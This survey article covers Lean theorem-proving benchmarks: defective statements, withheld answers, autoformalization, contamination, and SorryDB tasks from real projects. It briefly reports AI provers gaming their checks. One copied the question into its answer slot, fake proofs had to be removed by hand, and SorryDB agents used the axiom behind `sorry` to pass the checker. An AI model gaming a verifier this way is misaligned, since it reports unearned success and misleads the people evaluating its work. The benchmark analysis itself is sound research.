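In a newer check, Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checkers over 13 releases of five benchmarks and found 398 defects that Lean could certify, such as counterexamples and contradictory hypotheses. Eight were in version 2s and eight in version 2c, including three counterexamples in each. But Ospanov and colleagues say they supply a compiling proof of every corrected statement. Lean should never accept both a proof of a statement and a counterexample to it, so either one of the checks was faulty or the two groups looked at different files.

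Ammanamanchi and colleagues also directly tested how impossible problems affect scores. They gave two small provers 20 statements with certified defects, drawn from four collections, and neither prover solved any. After they corrected the statements, one prover solved three and the other solved two. These numbers are tiny, but even a perfect prover would have scored zero on the original statements.

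### Proving with the answer supplied or withheld

miniF2F and the PutnamBench launch tests gave provers the answer, a practice that Liu and colleagues call "Easy Mode". In "Hard Mode", the prover has two gaps to fill:

```lean
abbrev answer : Set ℝ := sorry

theorem find_all :
    {x : ℝ | x ^ 2 = 2 * x} = answer := by
  sorry
```

The intended answer for the first gap is the set containing 0 and 2. On a problem from the 2009 IMO shortlist, Liu and colleagues saw a prover copy the question into the answer slot, a trick Topaz had warned about.

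Even when the answer must be true or false, it can simply restate the question. In the PutnamBench thread, Topaz defined an answer as true if the Riemann hypothesis holds and false otherwise. He could then prove that his answer was equivalent to the hypothesis without settling it. Mario Carneiro proposed that the grader inspect the answer and accept only a literal "True" or "False". *h1* (2026), a paper about a prover of that name, describes a more general policy. Its benchmark either fixes the answer in advance or asks for an object with stated properties, and omits problems where neither approach would preserve the original question.

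Liu and colleagues separated finding the answer from proving it. GPT-OSS-120B, an open language model from OpenAI, first solved the problem in English, with up to 30 rounds of checking and correcting its own work. It then wrote its answer into the Lean statement, and Goedel-Prover-V2 had 32 attempts to prove it. Because the answer was already filled in, the prover could not put a copy of the question in its place.

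The language model found the right answer to 293 (86%) of the 340 PutnamBench problems that ask for one, but the whole system solved only 19 of them. Including problems that ask only for a proof, the system solved 36 of 660, while Goedel-Prover-V2 had solved 43 with the answers supplied. On miniF2F, the model found every answer, and the system solved 201 of 244 problems, compared with 215 for Goedel-Prover-V2. Some of that difference may come from errors that the authors corrected when they rewrote the statements.

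Liu and colleagues argue that supplying the answer can make a problem much easier. Their results support this less than one might expect, since the prover solved only seven fewer PutnamBench problems when the answers were withheld. For this system, the difficulty was in the formal proof. But a weak prover mostly solves easy problems, whose answers are probably easy to find too.

The drop in score could be larger for a strong prover. If it could prove every true statement it received, and the same language model found the answers, it would solve the 320 problems that ask only for a proof and 293 of the rest, or 613 of 660 (93%). A full score with the answers supplied would overstate its ability to do the original exam questions by about seven percentage points. A better language model would presumably reduce this gap.

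The layout of a statement also mattered. When Liu and colleagues gave Goedel-Prover-V2 the two-gap statements directly, it solved 57 of the miniF2F problems, after fake proofs were removed by hand, compared with 201 when the other model had filled in the answer. It solved fewer partly because it had to find the answers itself. Liu and colleagues also attribute the drop to its training, which had not included statements of this form.

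### Starting from the English problem

Even when a corrected benchmark leaves out the answer, the prover starts from a finished formal statement, while a contestant starts from the problem in English. Ospanov and colleagues therefore built a pipeline in which one model translated each problem into Lean (autoformalization) and another tried to prove the result. Human experts then compared each theorem with the original problem and gave no credit if the translation had simplified it too much.

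In published results, the best translator reached 97% accuracy on miniF2F and the best prover reached 69%. If their failures were independent, a pipeline combining them should solve about 67% of the problems (0.97 × 0.69 ≈ 0.67). A pipeline of the best models in the literature reportedly solved only about 36%.

The headline figure for the corrected benchmark is 70%, up from 36%, but only part of that improvement is due to the corrections. The 70% was obtained with a stronger prover, Goedel-Prover-V2, on the test set of version 2s. The same prover and translator scored 49% on version 1, so the new version accounts for about 20 points of the improvement. They scored 61.5% on version 2c, which is closer to the real exams.

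The 20 points came from more of the proved statements earning credit, not from more proofs. On version 1, the pair proved 77.5% of the translated statements, but many of those were too simple to earn credit. On version 2s, they proved slightly fewer, 74.2%, but nearly all of those counted, partly because the English was clearer. For example, version 1 defined one problem with a row of dots inside nested square roots, and the translator from the Kimina project got it wrong. It translated the problem correctly once the authors had spelled out the sequence behind the dots.

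Grading by other language models had also made the translators look better than they were. In the usual automated check, one model translates the Lean statement back into English, and a second decides whether the result matches the original problem. For a translator called Herald, with 128 attempts per problem, this check accepted 97.5% of version 1's test problems, while human experts accepted 62.7%. For Kimina's translator, the figures were 98.4% and 90.6%.

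Ospanov and colleagues say that the judge often treated small discrepancies as negligible when they changed the meaning. The number of attempts probably mattered too. The humans looked only at the first translation that compiled. If the judge accepts a problem when any of the 128 attempts passes, even a fairly reliable judge will do badly. For example, if all 128 translations are wrong and the judge wrongly accepts each with a probability of 3%, it will accept at least one 98% of the time (1 − 0.97¹²⁸ ≈ 0.98). With a single attempt, the judge was stricter than the humans, accepting 49.6% of Herald's translations while they accepted 55.3%.

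*Beyond Compilation* (2026) measured how often a Lean statement compiles without being faithful to the problem, and found gaps of 6.5 percentage points for Kimina Prover and 14.5 for Goedel Prover. It also flagged 18 of its own source statements as faulty. One equated the ordinary angle between a vector and its rotated copy with the angle of rotation, which is wrong for rotations of more than 180 degrees.

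Language models are more useful for flagging possible errors in formal statements than for confirming that the statements are correct. When Ammanamanchi and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to look for six kinds of error in 92 problems, it found 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its warnings were correct, so an expert would have to separate the real errors from the false alarms.

Experts who check formal statements also make mistakes. One of the main examples that Ammanamanchi and colleagues give of a missing hypothesis is a linear algebra exercise about a finite-dimensional vector space V. The exercise is to show that V has a subspace that a linear map T sends onto the whole range of T, and that shares only the zero vector with the null space of T. The Lean version leaves out "finite-dimensional", which they consider essential. But the Lean statement is still true, and more general than the exercise,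 because such a subspace exists in every vector space given the axiom of choice, which Lean includes.

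## Could the models have seen the answers?

Even a faithful formal statement is a poor test if the problem was in the prover's training data. Letson and colleagues, who raised the leakage objection, add that it is hard to tell memory from reasoning now that many provers use off-the-shelf language models. How serious the leakage is depends on whether the model learned the idea of a proof, its Lean code or only the style of the problems.

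### What a model could have picked up

The ideas for the proofs are the easiest part to find, because PutnamBench's problems go back to 1962 and people have been publishing solutions in ordinary language for decades. A model that has read them may know the answer and the key step, but it still has to write the proof in Lean. This knowledge helped very little in July 2024, when the solutions were already public and GPT-4o proved one problem out of 640.

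*LEAP* (Kung, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Pro on 60 olympiad-style problems that experts had formalized, with and without a correct informal proof. In both cases, the model solved 20% of the easier half and 3.3% of the harder half, given 128 attempts per problem. Yet the blueprint system of Chung and colleagues solved nine difficult problems once it had informal proofs to plan from. An informal proof seems to help mainly when the prover is already good at turning ideas into Lean. If so, the old Putnam solutions became more useful as the provers improved.

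A hint can even lower a model's performance. In *MathAdv* (Yuan, Sehwag and colleagues, 2026), two general-purpose DeepSeek models improved when told which theorem or method a problem called for, but two early versions of Goedel-Prover, a specialized prover, did substantially worse.

A posted Lean proof is a more serious problem, because a model can reproduce it without solving anything. According to *miniCTX* (2024), which introduced a benchmark of theorems from real projects, miniF2F's repository contained full proofs of 72 of the 244 test problems. These proofs were in Lean 3 but easy to translate. Another 12 problems, all from the IMO, had proofs in Mathlib or in Compfiles, a catalog of formalized competition problems. At least 84 test problems (34%), including 12 of the 19 from the IMO, therefore had complete proofs on GitHub.

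Nearly all modern language models train on public GitHub code, and some teams collect Lean code on purpose. *LEAN-GitHub* (2024) describes one such collection and a prover that was trained on it, then tested on both miniF2F and PutnamBench. But a prover that had only memorized those 84 proofs would score just 34% on miniF2F. Seed-Prover solved 243 of the 244 problems in July 2025, so it must have solved most of the rest without having seen their proofs, unless many more had appeared by then.

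In the 2024 forum thread, Tsoukalas remarked that many recent provers had used the validation half of miniF2F for more than evaluation. Its problems come from the same contests as the test half and have the same format, so a model that trains on them learns mostly how such statements look and which tactics tend to prove them. That skill is probably less useful in a research project than on the test half. Tsoukalas proposed dividing PutnamBench by exam year, with the older problems available for training and the newer ones kept for testing, but the scores that provers now report include problems from every year.

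Synthetic training data can bring a model much closer to the test problems. In *Pythagoras-Prover*, Leang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe making such data for a family of open provers. For the hardest part of the collection, they started with about 329,000 problems from olympiads, the AMC, the AIME, a problem-solving forum and the upper levels of MATH. A language model wrote four variants of each problem, and other models translated the variants into Lean and tried to prove them. Lean accepted about 339,000 of the results. They used the original problems later in training, for reinforcement learning.

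Because miniF2F draws on the same sources, a model may have been trained on a close variant of a test problem and so have seen most of the proof without seeing the problem itself. Leang and colleagues concede that their results do not rule out overlap between families of theorems. Practicing on past papers is accepted for human contestants, whose scores are supposed to measure skill at that contest, but people want to use a prover's score to judge how well it would do on other mathematics.

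A benchmark can also influence a prover when none of its problems are in the training data. Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *MathArena*, count using a benchmark to choose settings or pick between versions of a model as contamination. Suppose a prover has an even chance of solving each of 60 of miniF2F's 244 test problems and always gets the same result on the others. Its total will then have a standard deviation of √(60 × ¼) ≈ 3.9 problems across runs. If a team tries 20 equally good versions and reports the best one, it can expect to gain about seven problems, or three percentage points, by luck alone. This is enough to reorder a leaderboard, but much smaller than the progress on PutnamBench during 2025.

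### Why PutnamBench came without proofs

To limit leakage, Tsoukalas and colleagues released PutnamBench's formal statements without proofs and planned to keep it that way. PutnamBench therefore avoided the worst of miniF2F's problem, since nobody could download a set of Lean proofs along with the statements.

The policy could not affect solutions in ordinary language, and it does not bind anyone else. The startup Axiom Math has put Lean proofs of the entire 2025 Putnam exam on GitHub, and Google has published LEAP's proofs of the same problems. A developer could also train on PutnamBench without published proofs, by using reinforcement learning to have a prover practice on the problems until it found its own proofs. Outsiders can't tell from a score whether anyone has done this.

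### Looking for overlap

The most direct test for leakage is to search the training data. *Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization* (2024) used a simple version of this test for ProofNet, a collection of undergraduate theorems. The search ignored comments, theorem names and spacing, and looked for formal statements that nearly matched. It flagged four of the twelve worked examples in a prompt from earlier research, which shows that problems can leak through a model's prompt as well as through its training.

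Such a search will miss an English solution, a proof for another proof assistant or a rephrased statement. Outsiders also can't run it on models such as GPT, Claude or Gemini, whose developers keep the training data private, but outsiders can search the web instead. When Balunovic and colleagues did this for two school contests held in February 2025, they found that similar versions of 8 of the 30 AIME problems were already online, as was a similar version of 1 of the 30 from HMMT, a harder and less famous contest. Most of these were easy problems that hardly affected the results.

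### Renaming and rewording

If a model relies on recognizing a problem, disguising the problem should lower its score. *Evaluating the Architectural Reasoning Capabilities of LLM Provers* (Li, 2026) tests this on the Natural Number Game, a Lean tutorial in which players build up arithmetic from a few axioms. The game has 68 theorems and uses neither Mathlib nor the powerful search tactics. Li randomly replaced characters in the names of definitions and theorems, so that `add a b = add b a` might become `q7x a b = q7x b a`. Each model attempted every theorem five times at each of six levels of disguise, from none to complete.

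GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored significantly lower on the disguised versions (p = 0.024 and p = 0.0001). Three models that reason at length before answering showed no significant change: DeepSeek-R1 (p = 0.16), GPT-5 (p = 0.086) and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 (p = 0.31). All five took longer, but some of the delay may be unrelated to reasoning, because random strings break into more tokens than English words do.

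This is moderately reassuring about the reasoning models. Their scores may still have dropped by an amount too small for the experiment to detect, and GPT-5's result is not far from the usual threshold. The disguise leaves the logical structure intact, so a model could in principle still recognize ordinary arithmetic, although Li saw no model try to translate the names back. The failures of the other two models are also ambiguous, because the disguise removes names that tell the reader what a lemma is for, and a person who had never seen the game would miss that information too.

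Leang and colleagues had a language model write five altered versions of each miniF2F test problem, for example by generalizing or reformulating it, and kept the two that differed most. With 32 attempts per problem, Goedel-Prover-V2 solved 88.1% of the originals but 83.6% of the variants. The team's own larger model fell from 89.8% to 85.0%, even though it had trained on variants of the same kind.

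Memorization is one explanation for these drops, but the variants may also be harder. Leang and colleagues checked that each variant was a well-formed Lean theorem, which does not guarantee that it has a proof. In one comparison, the share of problems that none of the four provers solved rose from 9.0% to 13.9%, about as much as the individual scores fell. This rise would occur if some variants were false or harder to prove, or if all four models had memorized the same originals.

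Yuan and colleagues had experts reword the problems, which should make mistakes rarer. Their 30 pairs come from a wider benchmark of undergraduate and graduate mathematics. In one pair, the original defines a set as all weighted averages of three points in the plane and asks for a proof that certain inequalities describe it. The reworded version asks for a proof that the inequalities describe the smallest convex set containing the three points. Both sets are the same triangle, but the solver has to know that the two definitions are equivalent.

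Goedel-Prover-V2 solved six problems only in their original form and none only in the reworded form. If the two forms were equally hard for it, the probability of a split this lopsided would be about 0.03. The split was four to nil for DeepSeek-R1 (0.125) and two to one for GPT-5.4. Of the 14 models compared, 11 did better on the originals and the other three showed no difference. These results are not independent, because the models were tested on the same 30 problems and several are versions of one another. Some reworded problems also need an extra step in Lean, such as linking the smallest convex set to weighted averages. The results are good evidence that provers are sensitive to wording and weaker evidence that they had memorized anything.

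Testing a model on reworded problems can also miss leakage that did happen. Balunovic and colleagues point out that an altered problem usually needs the same reasoning as the original, so a model that has memorized the method will still do well.

### Comparing old contests with new ones

Balunovic and colleagues compared models' scores on the 2024 and 2025 editions of the same contest. One year's exam may be easier than another's, so they used human results for comparison. If contestants at a given rank scored about the same in both years, a model at that level should too.

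Many models scored 10 to 20 percentage points higher on the 2024 AIME than this comparison predicted, and QwQ-Preview-32B scored about 40 points higher. The gap was much smaller on HMMT, which developers are less likely to have included in their training data. This is some of the clearest evidence that contest problems leak into training data and that this raises scores.

The concern about models having seen the answers does not carry over directly to Lean. An AIME answer is a whole number below 1,000, and a model that remembers it gets full marks. In miniF2F, the statement already includes the number, so remembering it doesn't help the prover write the full proof. The best models also did very well on the new exams, with GPT-5 averaging 91% across four contests from 2025. This suggests that they had considerable ability, even if their older scores may have been inflated.

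### The 2025 Putnam exam

The same comparison is possible for formal proofs, because the Putnam exam has twelve new problems each December. The 2025 exam took place on 6 December. According to Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025*, the company's prover solved eight of the problems in Lean by the end of the competition and the other four over the following days. The median human score was 2 out of 120, and the highest was 110.

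The eight proofs are the evidence least likely to be contaminated, because nobody could have trained a model on solutions that did not exist yet. Similar problems might have appeared earlier, as with the AIME, but this is unlikely to explain all eight. The proofs are also long, with the full set of twelve ranging from 340 to 2,054 lines. The last four are slightly more likely to be contaminated, because solutions in ordinary language could have begun to circulate by then.

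Other provers' results on the exam can be compared with their PutnamBench scores. *MerLean-Prover* (Li, Zhu and Ren, 2026) lists the result for Seed-Prover 1.5, and Kung and colleagues ran the other two provers themselves.

| Prover | Putnam 2025 | PutnamBench |
|---|---|---|
| Seed-Prover 1.5 | 11 of 12 (92%) | 580 of 660 (88%) |
| Hilbert | 4 of 12 (33%) | 462 of 660 (70%) |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 43 of 660 (7%) |

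Seed-Prover 1.5 did as well on the new exam as on the old ones, and ByteDance published its paper in the same month as the exam, which left little time to train on the solutions. But twelve problems are a small sample. A prover with a true success rate of 66% would solve 11 or more of them about one time in twenty.

Hilbert's result looks more like what leakage would produce, because with a 70% chance on each problem, it would solve four or fewer of the twelve only about 1% of the time. But the two runs used different budgets and different language models, and the 2025 exam may have been harder than average. Goedel-Prover-V2's score of zero is almost no evidence either way, because at its PutnamBench success rate, it would fail all twelve problems about 45% of the time.

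Two systems from 2026 later solved all twelve problems. MerLean-Prover, which runs on Claude Opus 4.7, took 789 minutes in total, and LEAP, which runs on Gemini 3.1 Pro, took 822, compared with 2,682 for AxiomProver. Both papers came out after Axiom Math had published its proofs, so unlike the first eight, these results are not a fresh test.

In Kung and colleagues' experiments, Gemini 3.1 Pro by itself solved none of the twelve problems in 128 attempts at each, so it had evidently not memorized any of the proofs well enough to write one out. It could still have remembered the main idea or a few key lemmas, which an agent that plans, checks and retries could use.

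Memorized answers therefore can't explain all of a modern prover's score. It is much less clear how much leakage inflated the older results. Measuring this would require running the same prover with the same budget on old and new problems of equal difficulty, and the Putnam has only twelve new problems a year. Even many more new contest problems would not show whether the same skill carries over to real formalization work.

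## How does formalization work differ from solving a competition problem?

A prover receives a contest problem as one finished statement that depends only on Mathlib. In a formalization project, people do much of the work before any statement is in that form, and some of it after the last proof.

### From a paper to a finished formalization

A Fourier series rebuilds a periodic function from simple waves. In 1966 Lennart Carleson proved that, for a large class of periodic functions, this series converges to the function at almost every point. *Formalizing Carleson's Theorem in Lean* (Becker, de Frutos-Fernández and colleagues, 2026) describes how a mostly volunteer group formalized a recent generalization of this theorem and then derived Carleson's result for continuous functions from it.

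The organizers started with a 30-page proof written for specialists. After a very brief attempt to formalize it directly, they decided they needed a blueprint, which is a much more detailed proof in ordinary language, split into small lemmas. (The prover built by Chung and colleagues writes similar plans for itself.) The Carleson blueprint had 179 lemmas. The organizers wanted each lemma to be written so that someone who knew no harmonic analysis, the theorem's field, could formalize it from its text and the definitions and lemmas it cited.

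The next step is to write the definitions in Lean. *Formalization of Brownian motion in Lean* (Degenne, Ledvinka and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar project on Brownian motion, the standard mathematical model of continuous random movement. It explains that a concept can always be defined in Lean in several ways, so contributors have to agree on one early or their code will be incompatible. For Carleson's theorem, Floris van Doorn wrote most of the definitions and lemma statements himself and left the proofs to others. Software turned the blueprint into a graph showing which lemmas had proofs and which lemmas depended on them.

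The organizers opened the project to the public in June 2024 and posted tasks on the Lean forum, usually one lemma at a time. Volunteers claimed them, and at least one other contributor reviewed each addition. Letson and colleagues plotted the number of open `sorry` placeholders over the project. The number jumped whenever somebody added a new section of statements without proofs, then fell gradually as people proved them. A jump was a sign of progress because somebody had worked out what to prove next. Part of the blueprint did not exist at the launch, so some later jumps were inevitable. The project finished in July 2025 with 28 contributors and about 35,600 lines of code.

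A finished formalization project still needs upkeep. Reservoir (2026), the registry of Lean packages, lists two versions of the Brownian-motion project from 24 July 2026, an hour apart, one for Lean 4.32.0 and one for a release candidate of 4.33.0. In the forum thread *SorryDB project* (2025), Lenny Taelman, a founder of the SorryDB benchmark, which consists of unfinished proofs from real projects, argued that coping with varying and recent versions of Lean is a fundamental part of real-world conditions. Contributors to the Carleson project were also still moving general results into Mathlib more than a year after finishing, with 111 batches accepted by September 2026.

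### Why a project's lemmas are different

Most contest problems use ordinary numbers, which Lean's tactics handle well. In the Carleson project, many quantities could be infinite, so contributors did much of their work with numbers from 0 to ∞, including ∞. For these numbers, `linarith` does not work and `ring` cannot prove that x − x = 0. According to Becker and colleagues, neither `ring` nor `norm_num`, a tactic for numerical calculations, can show that (3/5) × (5/3) = 1. Mathlib had no way to reduce such goals to ordinary arithmetic until August 2026.

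Mathlib's definitions did not fit these numbers either. Its basic theory of integrable functions assumed that their values had finite size, so the contributors generalized it, changing about 3,800 lines of code in three rounds. This let them use the standard definition of an important function in the proof instead of the blueprint's clumsier substitute. Solving a contest problem never requires deciding whether to change the definitions.

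Contributors also have to choose how general a lemma should be. Gouëzel and Lin (2025) discussed on a forum whether a lemma needed to assume that there is always another point between any two. Gouëzel doubted that it did, because the lemma seemed to hold for the whole numbers too, and suggested a proof that might avoid the assumption.

In formalization, a change to one lemma can spread through a long chain of others. Many lemmas in the Carleson project bound one quantity by a constant times another, and later constants depend on earlier ones. The constants typically have the form 2 to the power na³, where a describes the space and n rises from 1 or 2 in the first lemmas to 443 in the main theorem. If correcting a lemma made its constant slightly larger, every result that relied on it needed correcting too. The contributors therefore defined each constant by a formula in the earlier ones,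 so that Lean would update the rest. After finishing, they found that all the proofs still worked with a 7 in place of a 100 near the start of the chain, which reduced the 443 to 46.

Some statements are false as written. The Carleson proof divides space into nested "cubes", each with a scale indicating its size, and the first blueprint defined a cube as only a set of points. But in a space with gaps, the set alone does not determine the scale. If a point has no neighbors within a distance of 10, the balls of radius 1 and radius 10 around it contain the same points. The mathematician Georges Gonthier noticed this, and the organizers made the scale part of the definition. Other lemmas needed extra hypotheses.

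PutnamBench had false statements too, but every statement in it now has a proof, while nobody can be sure in advance that a new lemma has one. Taelman (2025) warned in *The SorryDB project* that many open placeholders are unprovable, because the statement lacks a hypothesis or uses a definition that is itself only a `sorry`. For example, if the definition of a number is still a `sorry`, Lean treats it as an unspecified number, and no prover can show that it is positive.

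A placeholder can also be in the middle of a proof. In a toy example of Taelman's, the author starts to prove x + 1 > x by induction, deals with x = 0, rearranges the other case and then writes `sorry`. The remaining goal is to show that y + (1 + 1) > y + 1, given that y + 1 > y. In a real project there may be dozens of assumptions at such a point, with names and forms that depend on everything the author has done so far. A prover trained only to write whole proofs has to work out what those assumptions are and what is left to prove before it can continue.

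Sometimes the whole task is to find the right lemma. One placeholder in a project on the central limit theorem required a proof that a certain function was integrable. Letson and colleagues found that language models without a search tool failed to reconstruct the argument, while an agent with one solved the task by finding a suitable Mathlib lemma. Lean's ordinary tactics also solved it. But the necessary lemma may not exist yet. A comment beside a placeholder in the project to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem describes a general fact about groups that somebody should prove first.

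Competition setters choose problems that a good student can solve in a few hours, often with a clever idea, but the lemmas in a formalization project need not have short solutions. Much of a project's code proves routine conditions that a paper would leave out, such as that a function is integrable. The organizers of the Carleson project tried to reduce this work by restricting the main argument to finite collections of cubes and balls. They later regretted the restriction, because the unusual finite arguments had caused most of the mathematical errors in the first blueprint.

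Project proofs are not always long, however. In *miniCTX*, the benchmark drawn from real projects, the average human proof ranged from under 2 lines in a scientific-computing library to 27 lines in a project on a conjecture in combinatorics. Among the miniF2F problems that had proofs, the average was 3 lines.

### A missing step in the Brownian-motion project

One SorryDB task shows how much can depend on a definition that exists only in the project. It concerns paths, which are functions that give a position at each time. A path is càdlàg (from the French for "right-continuous with left limits") if, at every time, its position just afterwards approaches its position at that time, and its position just before approaches some limit. That limit can differ from the path's position at that time, so the path may jump. For example, a path that stays at 0 until time 1 and is at 2 from then on is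 càdlàg, with a left limit of 0 at time 1.

The project's documentation page, *cadlag functions*, gives the definition in a very general form. For real-valued paths it amounts to this:

```lean
structure IsCadlag (f : ℝ → ℝ) : Prop where
  right_continuous : ∀ t,
    ContinuousWithinAt f (Set.Ioi t) t
  left_limit : ∀ t, ∃ l,
    Filter.Tendsto f (nhdsWithin t (Set.Iio t)) (nhds l)
```

`Set.Ioi t` is the set of times after t, and `Set.Iio t` is the set of times before it. A proof that a path is càdlàg has to supply both fields.

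The task was to show that if every path of a random process X is càdlàg, then so is every path of its squared norm ‖X‖², the square of its distance from zero. This matters because the project is also building a theory of stochastic integrals, which are integrals with respect to a random process. One of the early steps in the online blueprint, *Formalization of a Brownian motion and of stochastic integrals in Lean*, is to show that the squared norm of a certain kind of càdlàg process is also càdlàg. The blueprint's chapter on local martingales alone has about 60 numbered definitions and results, many of them about càdlàg processes.

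The proof on paper takes one sentence. Squaring the norm is continuous, so it preserves limits from either side, and if the original path has left limit l, the new path has left limit ‖l‖². In the example above, the new path jumps from 0 to 4.

Letson and colleagues printed three attempts at the task. Goedel-Prover-V2 restated the assumption that X is càdlàg, then listed four further claims and wrote `sorry` for each. One claim, that the norm is continuous, is already in Mathlib. Another, that the squared path is left-continuous, is false in general. A path that jumps from 0 to 4 is a counterexample, so the outline could not be completed. The proof didn't need this claim anyway, because on the left, being càdlàg requires only that a limit exists.

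Google's Gemini Flash 3, running as an agent with a tool for searching Mathlib, had the right idea: combine the fact that X is càdlàg with the continuity of the squared norm. It tried to do this with a lemma called `continuous_comp`, but no such lemma existed for càdlàg paths. The guess was reasonable, since the lemma would have been true and its name resembles those of real Mathlib lemmas about continuous functions. The agent kept searching instead of building the proof itself. Searching Mathlib was unlikely to help with a definition from the project, and the project's own page on càdlàg functions lists only one theorem, about a different property.

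The same model succeeded without the search tool, when it could only submit attempts and read Lean's error messages. It looked at what the definition required and supplied the two fields directly. For a single real-valued path, the proof looks like this:

```lean
example (f : ℝ → ℝ) (hf : IsCadlag f) :
    IsCadlag (fun t ↦ ‖f t‖ ^ 2) where
  right_continuous t :=
    (hf.right_continuous t).norm.pow 2
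  left_limit t :=
    let ⟨l, hl⟩ := hf.left_limit t
    ⟨‖l‖ ^ 2, hl.norm.pow 2⟩
```

The first field uses the right-continuity of f and two Mathlib facts, that taking norms and squaring both preserve right-continuity. The second takes the left limit l of f, gives ‖l‖² as the new limit, and proves this using the corresponding facts about limits.

This is one task, and the agent with the search tool solved slightly more tasks overall. But human contributors have run into a similar gap between the project's definitions and Mathlib. Lin (2026) proposed a new way to measure closeness between times that would make the right-continuous functions exactly the continuous ones. Contributors could then use Mathlib's theorems about continuous functions instead of proving them again for right-continuous ones.

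### Does seeing the rest of the file help?

In 2024, *miniCTX* tested how much provers benefit from local context, the definitions and lemmas that exist only in the project. The benchmark has 762 theorems from six sources, including research projects, a textbook and recent additions to Mathlib. On average, nearly 19,000 tokens of code precede the theorem in its file, compared with about 150 in miniF2F, where most of them are commands that load the library.

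With eight attempts per theorem, GPT-4o proved 11.7% of theorems from the statement alone and 27.1% when it could also see the earlier part of the file. The researchers also trained two versions of a small model. The version that saw only the current goal proved 19.5% of the theorems, and the version that also saw some of the file proved 35.9%. On miniF2F, the same two models scored 32.8% and 33.6%, so someone comparing only those scores would have had almost no reason to prefer the second, which was far better at project work.

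The researchers then removed parts of one file to see which ones GPT-4o relied on. It proved 9% of the theorems when it could see the definitions, 22% when it could also see the statements of earlier lemmas, and 34% when it could see their proofs too. Neighboring proofs often follow the same pattern, so a model can adapt one to prove the next theorem. The càdlàg task apparently had no similar lemma to adapt, which may be why reading the definition mattered so much.

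More context did not always help. When the researchers added possibly relevant lemmas from other files, the small model's score fell from 35.9% to 30.2%.

These models are old, and a modern agent can open a project's files itself. More recently, Letson and colleagues found that letting a model compile its attempts inside the project and correct them helped more than giving it twice as many independent attempts. The experiment did not measure the effect of context separately, but error messages are one way a model can learn about unfamiliar definitions.

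### What competitions do prepare a prover for

Competition problems can still train a prover in skills that projects need, especially carrying out a long argument. In *miniCTX*, local context did not help the small model with the hardest proofs. On the main set from the combinatorics project, where proofs averaged 27 lines, it scored 5.6% with or without access to the file. A prover that has learned to plan long Putnam proofs might do better on these.

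A good blueprint also makes a project's lemmas more like contest problems. The Carleson organizers wrote theirs so that a volunteer could prove one lemma without understanding how it fitted into the whole. If a prover can read the project's definitions, such a lemma may be similar to the problems it was trained on.

Practice at finding false statements should carry over too. Carleson contributors often repaired a false lemma by adding a missing condition, as Chung and colleagues' system did, but they also had to check that the condition held everywhere the project used the lemma, which it always did. In a few cases, they needed help from experts who understood the whole proof to find a working repair.

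## How do provers fare on unfinished proofs from real projects?

Having provers fill gaps that people have left in their own projects is one way to test whether contest skills carry over. Taelman announced SorryDB in May 2025 as the basis for a continuously running competition of this kind, and Letson and colleagues published its first results in March 2026. The best agent solved 30.3% of the tasks, while the best specialized prover, a model trained for theorem proving, solved 11.3%. Letson and colleagues conclude that specialized provers underperform outside competition mathematics, but several other differences between the systems could also have produced this gap.

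### How SorryDB collects and checks its tasks

SorryDB draws on 78 public repositories from the Reservoir registry. A program scans the latest commit on every branch, including unfinished side branches, and records each `sorry` with its location and the goal to be proved there. It drops tasks from code that doesn't compile. It also drops any `sorry` that stands for a definition, such as a missing number, because Lean can't check whether the value filled in is the right one. If a goal occurs more than once, the program keeps only the most recent copy.

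Letson and colleagues tested provers on 1,000 of the 5,663 tasks in the January 2026 snapshot. They cycled through the repositories, taking the newest remaining task from each, so that no repository supplied more than 21. The sample has 562 tasks from formalization projects, 216 from teaching material, 89 from libraries, 85 from software tools for Lean and 48 from benchmarks.

This sampling gives less weight to Formal Conjectures, Google DeepMind's collection of research conjectures in Lean, which supplies 1,698 tasks in the full snapshot (30%) but only 20 in the sample. A score on the full snapshot would depend heavily on the ability to settle research conjectures, while the sample is closer to everyday formalization work.

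The software checks an answer by replacing the `sorry` with the prover's code and compiling the file. The file must then contain exactly one fewer `sorry`, and the goals of the others must be unchanged. Some agents got around this check by using the axiom behind `sorry` directly, so the team added a script to detect this. Provers could establish intermediate facts inside a proof but could not add imports or separate lemmas to the file.

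### The January 2026 scores

The table shows the share of the 1,000 tasks that each approach solved, ordered by best result. For the last column, the model received Lean's error messages after each failed proposal and could try again, up to 16 times in all.

| Approach | 1 attempt | 32 attempts | With error messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash with library search | – | – | 30.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10.8% | 20.5% | 27.9% |
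| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7.8% | 15.4% | 27.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 11.0% | 20.5% | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.2% | 13.2% | – |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 2.7% | 11.3% | – |
| Standard tactics | 8.4% | – | – |
| Qwen 3 | 5.0% | 8.1% | – |
| Kimina | 1.8% | 7.7% | – |

Together, these approaches solved 35.7% of the tasks, so the best agent missed 54 that something else solved.

The standard tactics, which involve no language model, include `ring`, `linarith`, the general-purpose search tactic `grind`, and `exact?`, which looks for an existing lemma that proves the goal outright. They solved more tasks than Kimina did in 32 attempts, and they solved a few that no language model did.

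Letson and colleagues suggest that contributors leave a gap open because filling it probably takes real insight, missing lemmas or a substantial rewrite. That can't be true of the 84 tasks that standard tactics solved, since anybody could have tried the same commands. Many of these gaps are exercises that a teacher left for students. The score counts a solved exercise the same as a lemma that a research project needs.

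Error messages helped more than extra attempts, and for Gemini 3 Flash they also cost less. Its 32 independent attempts per task cost $1,989 in total, or almost $10 per task solved. With error messages, the total was $792, or less than $3 per task solved. Goedel-Prover-V2 cost up to $11 per task solved, based on an upper estimate of its hosting price.

### Why the type of repository matters

All the provers did worse on tasks from formalization projects than on tasks from teaching material. The teaching tasks often take only a few steps or are already theorems in Mathlib. Kimina and Goedel-Prover-V2 did relatively better on the benchmark repositories. Letson and colleagues think this may be because the reinforcement learning for these two provers had focused on competition mathematics.

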